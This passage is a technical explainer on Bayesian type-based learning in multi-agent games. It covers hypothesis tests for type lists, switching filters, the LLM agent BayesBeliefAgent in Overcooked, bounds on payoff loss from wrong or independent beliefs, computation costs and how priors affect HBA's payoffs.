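The curve is a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy prove that the fluctuations of the average difference eventually follow a normal distribution, but early on they can be heavily lopsided. A normal curve falls to 1% of its peak height about three standard deviations from the mean, and chance produces a value farther out only 0.24% of the time. The test therefore rejects a true type less often than its nominal 1% level suggests. But it runs again after every new action, so a true type will occasionally fail, and a learner should react more to persistent rejection than to a single failure.

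Albrecht and Ramamoorthy use three scores. The first is the probability the type assigns to the observed action, divided by the probability it assigns to its most likely action. This score should average 0.85 if the partner is the "mostly A" type. With the partner who plays A with probability 0.3, it averages 0.475, so the test soon rejects the type. The second score measures how far the type's probability for the observed action is from its probability for an action drawn from the type. The third compares the overall frequency of each action with the average frequency the type predicts.

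For "coin", both of the scores based on single actions equal 1 whatever the partner does. Only the frequencies of the actions could count against "coin", and a partner who alternates between A and B plays each action as often as "coin" predicts. A designer who expects such partners should add a score that looks at consecutive actions.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 rounds each, with 2, 10 or 20 actions and partners whose action probabilities were drawn at random for every round. The hypothesis was correct in half of the interactions. Accuracy, the share of rounds in which the test gave the right verdict, was often close to 100% and did not fall as the number of actions grew. Using frequencies alone did very badly at rejecting wrong hypotheses, because all these partners have the same long-run frequencies. Fifty artificial records were enough, and even ten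 gave an average accuracy of 90%. Each round took less than 10 milliseconds.

The results were weaker for partners that react. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested three families of these in 78 games with two actions per player: trigger strategies and similar rules, decision trees, and neural networks. The test usually accepted correct hypotheses but had mixed success rejecting wrong ones. It uses only the situations that come up in play, so it can't reject a type that differs from the partner only in other situations. When the other player acted at random, which produced more varied situations, accuracy rose considerably, especially for decision trees. It stayed fairly low for neural networks, partly because some of them had almost identical action probabilities.

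A learner that keeps rejecting its types can replace the list or fall back on the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff. In the matching game, that strategy is to choose A and B with equal probability, which earns an average of 0.5 points a round whatever the partner does.

### Finishing the task anyway

A learner with the wrong types may still reach its goal. Suppose the partner alternates L, R, L, R, and the list contains "always R" and a type that repeats L, R, R. Each type predicts correctly in about half of all rounds. If the task is to match the partner once, the learner succeeds by the second round, when both types predict R and the partner plays it. Now suppose the list contains only a type that plays R, L, R, L. The learner expects to match the partner in every round but always picks the opposite action, so it never finishes. Albrecht and colleagues call a list critical if it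 can trap the learner in such a cycle.

The learner is compared with an ideal version of itself that always knows the other agents' current and future types. The only payoff is 1 point for completing the task.

| If the ideal learner | then the real one does too, provided that |
|---|---|
| has some chance of finishing | the list is not critical, and each action it picks has positive expected payoff for the ideal learner |
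| is certain to finish | the list is not critical, and it enters only states that the ideal learner might enter next |
| finishes with probability at least p | the list is not critical, and it picks only actions that the ideal learner might pick |
| finishes with probability at least p within t rounds | the two processes are bisimilar |

The third guarantee is exact if the learner does not discount the future. With discounting, the two probabilities can differ, but both lie between the lowest and highest success rates that the ideal learner's equally good actions allow. Two processes are bisimilar if their states can be grouped so that both move between the groups with the same probabilities. Model-checking programs can test for bisimilarity automatically.

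These conditions refer to the partner's true types, so a designer can check them only against partners whose behaviour is known. They help to choose a short list of types that is good enough for those partners, but they don't protect a learner from unfamiliar ones. The first three concern only whether the learner finishes, so they give no assurance to a learner that avoids a net loss only by finishing well.

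### Types that last for a while

A partner may head for one goal for a dozen rounds and then choose another. If the learner knows roughly how often this happens, it can use a filter, a form of Bayesian updating for a hidden state that moves. Let S(θ′, θ) be the probability that a partner of type θ′ in one round has type θ in the next. These probabilities form the switching matrix. Before each round, the learner moves its beliefs b forward, and after seeing action a it applies Bayes' rule:

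b̃(θ) = Σ_θ′ S(θ′, θ) · b(θ′)

b(θ) = b̃(θ) · π_j(H, a, θ) / Σ_θ′ b̃(θ′) · π_j(H, a, θ′)

If types never change, S is the identity matrix and the filter is the product posterior. If the game redraws types every round, every row of S equals Υ, and the belief before each round is Υ whatever the partner has done. The filter also covers the cases between these two extremes.

Suppose a partner is either "mostly A", playing A with probability 0.8, or "mostly B", playing A with probability 0.2, and switches type with probability 0.05 per round. The partner plays A ten times, then becomes "mostly B" and plays B five times. The table shows the belief that the partner is "mostly A" under three update rules, each starting from 0.5.

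| Record | Filter | Product posterior | Sum posterior | Filter's forecast of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten As | 0.983 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.761 |
| then one B | 0.781 | 1.000 | 0.745 | 0.652 |
| two Bs | 0.432 | 1.000 | 0.700 | 0.464 |
| three Bs | 0.164 | 1.000 | 0.662 | 0.318 |
| four Bs | 0.058 | 1.000 | 0.629 | 0.261 |
| five Bs | 0.028 | 0.999 | 0.600 | 0.245 |

The filter switches to the new type after two Bs. The product posterior needs as many Bs as there have been As, so the longer the first spell lasted, the longer it stays wrong. The sum posterior moves a little at every step but tends to a long-run average. If the two types are in use equally often, it tends to 0.5 and gives A a probability of one half, even in the middle of a long spell of one type. At best, when the types don't overlap, it gives the share of rounds each type has been in use, which is the wrong quantity for predicting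 the next round. HBA's original sum rule could follow a change of type because it discarded old rounds.

The filter is faster but less certain. Its belief in "mostly A" never rises above 0.983 in this example, and a single B, which "mostly A" plays one round in five, lowers it to 0.78. The next A brings it back to 0.92. Over 100 rounds with two switches, the filter's total log loss is at most about 12 nats more than that of an observer who always knows the current type. The product posterior's loss is about 28 nats more than the observer's when the three periods are of equal length.

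The designer has to supply the switching rate. A rate that is too low makes the filter slow to adapt, though still much faster than the product posterior. At 0.001 instead of 0.05, it takes five Bs after a long run of As for the filter's belief to switch. If the rate is unknown, the learner can run the filter at several candidate rates and update its belief in each by how well it forecasts. But the filter can't make up for a missing type. If its beliefs jump between types far more often than the switching matrix implies, the list probably lacks the partner's real type.

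The statistical test detects switches poorly because it averages over the whole record. If a partner switched from "mostly A" to "mostly B" after 1,000 rounds, even the plain average of the first score would take about 65 more rounds to move three standard deviations from its expected value. Restricting the test to recent rounds would shorten the delay.

### BayesBeliefAgent

Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, built an agent for partners of this kind. It plays a version of Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare and deliver dishes together. The types are skills such as chopping an ingredient or washing a plate, and each lasts for several steps. A language model chooses the agent's own skills, but a small separate calculation produces its belief about the partner.

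Instead of using a switching matrix, BayesBeliefAgent assumes that the partner's skill is constant within a window of at most ten steps and multiplies the likelihoods of the partner's moves in that window. When it sees the partner complete a skill, it starts again from a prior based on how often it has seen each skill completed, with one added to each count so that no skill has probability zero. In the filter's terms, the next skill is drawn afresh from these estimated probabilities. The agent doesn't know the partner's programme, so it estimates each likelihood as the probability that its own controller would make the same move when pursuing that skill. It raises the likelihoods of moves that could serve many skills, such as putting an object down, to the power 0.35. Because this tempering applies only to ambiguous moves, it can change which skill is most probable.

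The agent also checks its best guess in absolute terms before it updates. If the recent moves have a joint probability below 0.04 under the skill it currently believes in, and that belief has been stable and is at least 0.65, the agent interrupts what it is doing and asks the language model for a new plan. The threshold is crude because the joint probability is a product over a varying number of moves. Over ten moves, even the correct skill falls below the threshold if it gives each move a probability of 0.72.

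Goel and colleagues tested the agent in three kitchens with 12 partners trained to prefer particular jobs. They compared it with ProAgent, a language-model planner that does not revise its beliefs online, and with agents trained by reinforcement learning. One of the reinforcement-learning agents, TALENTS, uses a "fixed-share" rule, which moves a small part of every type's weight to the other types in each round, much as a filter does. The table gives average team rewards in the two more open kitchens.

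| Kitchen and partners' preference | BayesBeliefAgent (GPT-4o) | ProAgent | TALENTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, plating and washing | 1,533 | 732 | 1,212 |
| Open, chopping and potting | 337 | 388 | 398 |
| Open, fetching ingredients | 1,420 | 549 | 1,101 |
| Ring, plating and washing | 663 | 313 | 1,019 |
| Ring, chopping and potting | 231 | 161 | 935 |
| Ring, fetching ingredients | 506 | 271 | 1,237 |

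Goel and colleagues write that their agent, BayesBeliefAgent, beats ProAgent in every layout, but in the second layout it scored lower with GPT-4o and the two were nearly tied with GPT-5.2 (395 against 392). Scores also varied widely between games, with standard deviations often in the hundreds. In the third layout, where the players depend on each other completely, all the language-model agents scored close to zero. In seven of the nine settings, at least one agent trained by reinforcement learning beat BayesBeliefAgent.

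BayesBeliefAgent did better than ProAgent because it made better use of its beliefs about the partner. In the open kitchen, the two were about equally accurate, identifying the partner's skill correctly 79% and 78% of the time. Even with a correct estimate, ProAgent carried on with an unsuitable skill at 41% of decision points, compared with 20% for BayesBeliefAgent. Simpler rules for when to replan, such as every ten steps or whenever the partner finished something, earned similar rewards but required far more plans. With the first group of partners in the open kitchen, they led to between 43 and 169 replans per game, compared with 2 for BayesBeliefAgent.

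None of the experiments replaced the window with a switching filter or an ordinary product posterior, so they don't show whether the window is a good way to forget. Goel and colleagues also list as a limitation that the skills come from a fixed list written by hand, which brings back the missing-type problem.

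## What a wrong belief costs, and what a better one costs to compute

A wrong belief lowers the learner's payoff only if it changes what the learner does. Against a partner who always plays A, the sum posterior leaves a third of the learner's belief on "coin" forever, but the learner still plays A and earns its point every round. If the learner can also decline to guess and take a certain 0.9 points, it declines every round, because its forecast of A never rises above 5/6, and it gives up 0.1 points each time. With the product posterior, the forecast passes 0.9 after three As, and the learner then guesses A.

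### The one-round bound

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Let TV be this distance between the learner's forecast b of the others' actions and the true distribution p, and let R be the gap between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. Turning b into p means moving an amount TV of probability from some outcomes to others, which changes the expected payoff of any action by at most R × TV. If a is the best action under b and a* is the best under p, then

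u_p(a) ≥ u_b(a) − R·TV ≥ u_b(a*) − R·TV ≥ u_p(a*) − 2R·TV

where u_p and u_b are expected payoffs under p and b. The learner therefore loses at most 2R × TV, because it may overrate a and underrate a* by R × TV each. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, prove the same bound, with payoffs between 0 and 1, for a player who receives a message and draws slightly wrong conclusions from it.

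The factor of two is necessary. In the matching game, suppose the partner plays A with probability 0.6 and the learner's forecast is 0.49. The learner plays B and earns 0.4 instead of 0.6, a loss of 0.2 compared with the bound of 0.22.

For fixed types, a similar argument covers the whole remaining game, where R is now the range of the total payoff. Suppose the learner assigns probability 1 − ε to the true type. It chooses the plan with the highest expected payoff under its beliefs, so on average over those beliefs, its plan does at least as well as the best plan against the true type. Its plan can gain at most R over that best plan against the false types, which have total probability ε, so it loses at most R × ε/(1 − ε) against the true type. In 100 rounds of the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, the total payoff lies between −500 and 500, so a learner that assigns probability 0.99 to the true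 type loses at most about 10 points.

Errors add up across partners. If the learner gives each of ten partners a 5% chance of playing B, but they all always play A, its joint forecast is off by 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 0.40. The bound on its lost payoff is then 80% of the payoff range, which is little help.

### Trusting the belief or playing safe

A designer who does not know how wrong a learner's beliefs are can make the learner act on them only part of the time. In *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs*, Li, Handina and colleagues (2024) calculate what the player gives up by doing this in matching pennies, where a win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1. Their player best-responds to its belief with probability λ and otherwise tosses a fair coin.

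If the belief is right, the player falls short of the best possible payoff by at most 1 − λ. If the belief is arbitrarily wrong, the player can fall short by as much as 1 + λ. Li and colleagues prove that this trade-off is the best possible, since any strategy that falls short by at most 1 − λ when the belief is right can fall short by at least 1 + λ when it is wrong. A player who trusts the belief fully gets the best possible payoff if it is right but can fall short by 2 if it is wrong, while a player who only tosses a coin can fall short by 1 in either case. Li and colleagues also prove similar upper and lower bounds, which match up to constant factors, for games with many rounds and changing states.

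Such a hedge would have helped against the partner who played A with probability 0.3 while the learner became certain of "mostly A". The learner earned 0.3 points a round by trusting its belief. It would have earned 0.4 with λ = 1/2 and 0.5 with λ = 0.

*Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) points out that the payoff changes continuously with the opponent's strategy, so a slightly wrong model lowers the payoff only slightly, even with a full best response. A badly wrong model can lower it a lot. To guard against this, the paper suggests replacing the best response with a restricted Nash response, which assumes that the opponent follows the model only some of the time and otherwise plays as well as it can. This hedge is worth much less when the model's error is small.

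### Betting on a match

The bound above uses the joint forecast, which can be badly wrong even if every separate forecast is exactly right. In the example of the two partners, a coin decides each round which of them plays A, so they never choose the same action. Each round, the learner bets on either a match, which pays 1.5 if the partners choose the same action, or a difference, which pays 1 if they don't.

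A learner with separate beliefs correctly gives each partner a probability of 1/2 of playing A. It therefore thinks a match has probability 1/2, and it values the bet on a match at 0.75 and the bet on a difference at 0.5. It bets on a match and wins nothing in any round, although a bet on a difference would have paid 1 every time. A learner with the correlated posterior sees the first pair of actions and bets on a difference from then on.

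More data makes the sum posterior worse here. After one round the learner is certain of the pair it just saw, so it bets on a difference and wins. It switches to betting on a match, and loses, whenever its probability of a match exceeds 0.4, which happens when partner 1's share of As is between about 0.28 and 0.72. That share settles near one half, so the learner ends up always making the losing bet. Testing the partners one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, because each behaves exactly like a fair coin. The learner has to test its joint forecast, which gives ten rounds without a match a probability of 1 in 1,024.

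A learner with separate beliefs may lose nothing when the correlation is weaker. If the partners differ in a share d of rounds, betting on a match is still right as long as d is below 0.6. Above that, the learner loses 2.5d − 1.5 points a round.

The correlated posterior does not always recover the loss. If the coin assigns "mostly A" and "mostly B" instead, the bet on a difference earns 0.68 and the bet on a match earns 0.48. But under the correlated posterior, the learner gives a difference a 52% chance, so it expects 0.52 from the first bet and 0.72 from the second. It therefore picks the bet on a match, as it does with separate beliefs. With a posterior over the joint type distribution, it picks the bet on a difference.

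### When separate beliefs are enough

Suppose the learner instead earns a point for each partner whose action it matches. With the same two partners, it expects half a point from each, or 1 point in total, whether or not it knows about the correlation. In general, separate beliefs are enough if the learner's payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on one other agent:

u(a_i, a_1, …, a_n) = Σ_j u_j(a_i, a_j)

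When an agent's payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on its own action and one other agent's, the expected payoff of an action is the sum of the terms' expected values, so only each other agent's own action probabilities matter. Games in which every player's payoff has this form are called polymatrix games. *Social Network Games* (2012) describes them as games in which one player's action has the same influence on another's payoff whatever the remaining players do.

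A designer can check this property. Moving a little probability from (A, B) and (B, A) to (A, A) and (B, B) leaves each partner's own probabilities unchanged, but it leaves the expected payoff unchanged only if u(A, A) + u(B, B) equals u(A, B) + u(B, A). The bet on a match fails this test because one sum is 3 and the other is 0. With more partners or actions, the designer repeats the check for every pair of partners and every pair of actions, holding the other partners' actions fixed. Payoffs that pass every check are sums of the required form.

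The property applies only to a single round. If a third partner plays A only after the first two have matched, the learner's future payoff depends on the first two partners' joint action, even though its payoff in each round is a sum. When types are fixed, a joint prior can still speed up learning.

Some payoffs are close enough to sums that assuming independence is tolerable. For costs, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (*Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization*, 2009) measure how tolerable it is with the correlation gap. This is the expected cost under the worst joint distribution with the given separate probabilities, divided by the expected cost under independence. They suggest using the gap to decide whether correlations are worth the effort of learning.

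If the cost never falls when another agent acts, and each additional agent adds no more than it would have added to a smaller group, the gap is at most e/(e − 1), about 1.58. If additional agents add more and more, the gap can be very large. In an example based on theirs, ten customers each place an order with probability 1/2. Capacity for nine orders costs 9 in advance, capacity for ten costs 12, and each unit short costs 1,024 later. If the orders are independent, all ten customers order with probability 1/1,024, so buying capacity for nine has an expected cost of 10 and looks best. If the customers instead all order half the time and none order otherwise, the same decision has an expected cost of 521.

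Checking that every pair of agents is independent does not remove this risk. *Dimension Dependent Correlation Gap Bounds under Restricted Independence* (Ramachandra, 2026) studies well-behaved costs when every pair of agents is independent but larger groups need not be. Assuming pairwise independence can understate the worst expected cost by a factor of up to 4/3 with four agents. The largest possible factor is at least 1.336 with five agents and close to 1.58 with very many, where assuming full independence is no worse.

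These limits protect a learner that is minimising costs. But a learner may instead need help from at least one of ten partners, each of whom helps in 10% of rounds. If it assumes the partners act independently, it expects help in 65% of rounds. If they actually always act together, it gets help in only 10%.

### What the beliefs cost to compute

According to Albrecht and colleagues, the sum posterior takes time and memory proportional to the number of other agents times the number of types. The product posterior takes the same. The correlated posterior needs one entry for every type profile, so its time and memory grow as the number of types to the power of the number of agents.

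Running the types may take most of the computing time, since a type can be a slow programme. A naive computation of the correlated posterior runs one type per agent for every profile. Albrecht and colleagues point out that the learner can instead run each agent's types once per round and reuse the resulting probabilities. The table shows the effect when each agent has ten types.

| Other agents | Entries, separate beliefs | Entries, joint table | Types run per round, naive joint table | Types run per round, with reuse |
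|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 200 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 |
| 5 | 50 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 50 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 billion | 100 billion | 100 |

If running a type takes a millisecond, reuse cuts the time for five agents from more than eight minutes per round to 0.05 seconds, plus about 100,000 multiplications, which take almost no time. Reuse doesn't shrink the table, which at eight bytes per entry takes up 0.8 megabytes for five agents and 80 gigabytes for ten.

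In short games the learner doesn't need the table. The correlated posterior adds up one product of probabilities per round, so with equal priors it is a weighted average of one-round beliefs, each independent across agents. The learner can store each round's probabilities and compute expected payoffs from them. With five agents, that means storing 50 probabilities per round, which takes less memory than the table until round 2,000.

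The distribution posterior takes more computation because finding its most probable weights requires repeated passes over the record. With 1,000 rounds and five agents, one pass of expectation-maximisation handles about 50,000 numbers if the learner assumes the agents' types are independent, and 100 million if it doesn't.

### What planning costs

For a learner that looks ahead, planning soon takes more computation than updating beliefs. If the learner and five others have two actions each, every round has 64 possible joint actions. Looking three rounds ahead gives 262,144 courses of play, and looking five rounds ahead gives more than a billion. HBA also updates its beliefs along each imagined course. Over three rounds, it computes about 13 million belief entries with separate beliefs and 26 billion with the joint table. The joint table can therefore require too much computation inside the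 planner even when it is easy to maintain during play.

Planning even one round can take a lot of computation if the other agents have many actions. *Polynomial Expectation Property for Max-Polymatrix Games* (2025) notes that the naive way to compute an expected payoff goes through every combination of actions. With five partners and ten actions each, that is 100,000 combinations for each action the learner considers. If the payoff is a sum over partners, 50 terms are enough, and the learner doesn't need the joint table.

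The learner can also draw one type profile from its posterior and plan against that alone. If the types in it are deterministic, the only branches come from the learner's own choices, so ten rounds have 1,024 possible courses of play instead of about 10¹⁸. But the learner no longer weighs what an action would reveal, and the guarantee weakens as the number of partners grows, because the shortfall bound described earlier, one minus the probability that two draws from the posterior agree, applies to whole profiles. If the learner is 90% sure of each of five partners' types and gives the remaining 10% to one alternative, two draws agree on all five with probability 0.82⁵, or 0.37, and the bound is 63% of the payoff range. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* extends the bound to an agent that also draws its own unknown payoffs, where the two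 draws must agree on those payoffs as well.

### Priors that fade from the beliefs but not from the payoffs

With the product posterior and fixed types, the learner's prior soon has little effect on its beliefs. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs over Policy Types*, tested whether the prior also stops affecting payoffs. They used the same 78 two-action games and three families of types as the earlier hypothesis tests. In each game, both players rank the four outcomes from 1 to 4 without ties. HBA had ten hypothesised types, always including the partner's true one. Some partners were drawn at random from these types and played for 100 rounds. Others learned HBA's behaviour from its past actions and played for 10,000 rounds.

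The study compared ten ways to set the prior:

- a uniform prior, and a random one that put nearly all the probability on half of the types;
- four priors that favoured types offering a high payoff to HBA, a high payoff to the partner, a high sum of the two, or a high product;
- four priors that solved an optimisation problem for the same four goals. For each pair of types, they calculated the loss from planning against one when the partner had the other, and then minimised the worst expected loss.

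HBA usually identified the true type in under 20 rounds, and often within five, but the priors still affected its long-run payoffs. This happened with every class of types and partners, and many of the differences were statistically significant. Albrecht and colleagues explain that different priors can lead to different opening moves. The partner reacts to those moves, so play may already have taken a different course by the time HBA identifies the type.

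The grudger is an extreme case. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, a learner that gives equal probability to the grudger and the unconditional cooperator starts by cooperating. With the prior that favours types offering HBA a high payoff, the learner defects in the first round. Over five rounds it can earn at most 25 points against the unconditional cooperator and 17 against the grudger. The method raises these payoffs to the tenth power, which makes the unconditional cooperator 47 times as likely. If the partner is the grudger, the learner identifies it by the second round, but earns 5 points over 100 rounds instead of 302.

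Planning depth can make the effect of the prior larger or smaller. A learner that plans only one round ahead defects under either prior, because both types are about to cooperate and defection has the higher payoff. The prior starts to affect the learner's choice when it plans two rounds ahead, because its plan then includes the types' different responses. This matches the study's explanation of why deeper planning sometimes amplified the effect.

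Deeper planning can also help a learner recover from a bad start if the partner forgives. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat and the learner has opened with a defection. If the learner plans three rounds ahead, it calculates that cooperating twice and then defecting earns −5 + 3 + 5 = 3 points, whereas continued defection earns nothing. It therefore returns to cooperation, and the wrong prior lowers its total score by 6 points.

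Across the games, the prior that favoured high payoffs for HBA usually raised HBA's payoffs compared with the uniform prior, and the prior that favoured high payoffs for the partner raised the partner's payoffs, the total and the fairness score. The random prior made no consistent difference, so the gains didn't come merely from concentrating on fewer types. Albrecht and colleagues compare the effect to optimism under uncertainty. HBA starts by acting as if the partner were of a favourable type, gains if that is true, and otherwise soon corrects its belief. They conclude that designers could compute priors automatically instead of choosing them by hand.

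That conclusion rests on averages over many games and generated partners, and the grudger example shows how much a learner can lose by being optimistic about a partner who never forgives. The priors from the optimisation problem guard against such losses more directly, but their guarantee is for a learner that draws one type from its prior and plans against it. HBA averages over its types and updates its beliefs as it plans, so the bound may not hold for it.
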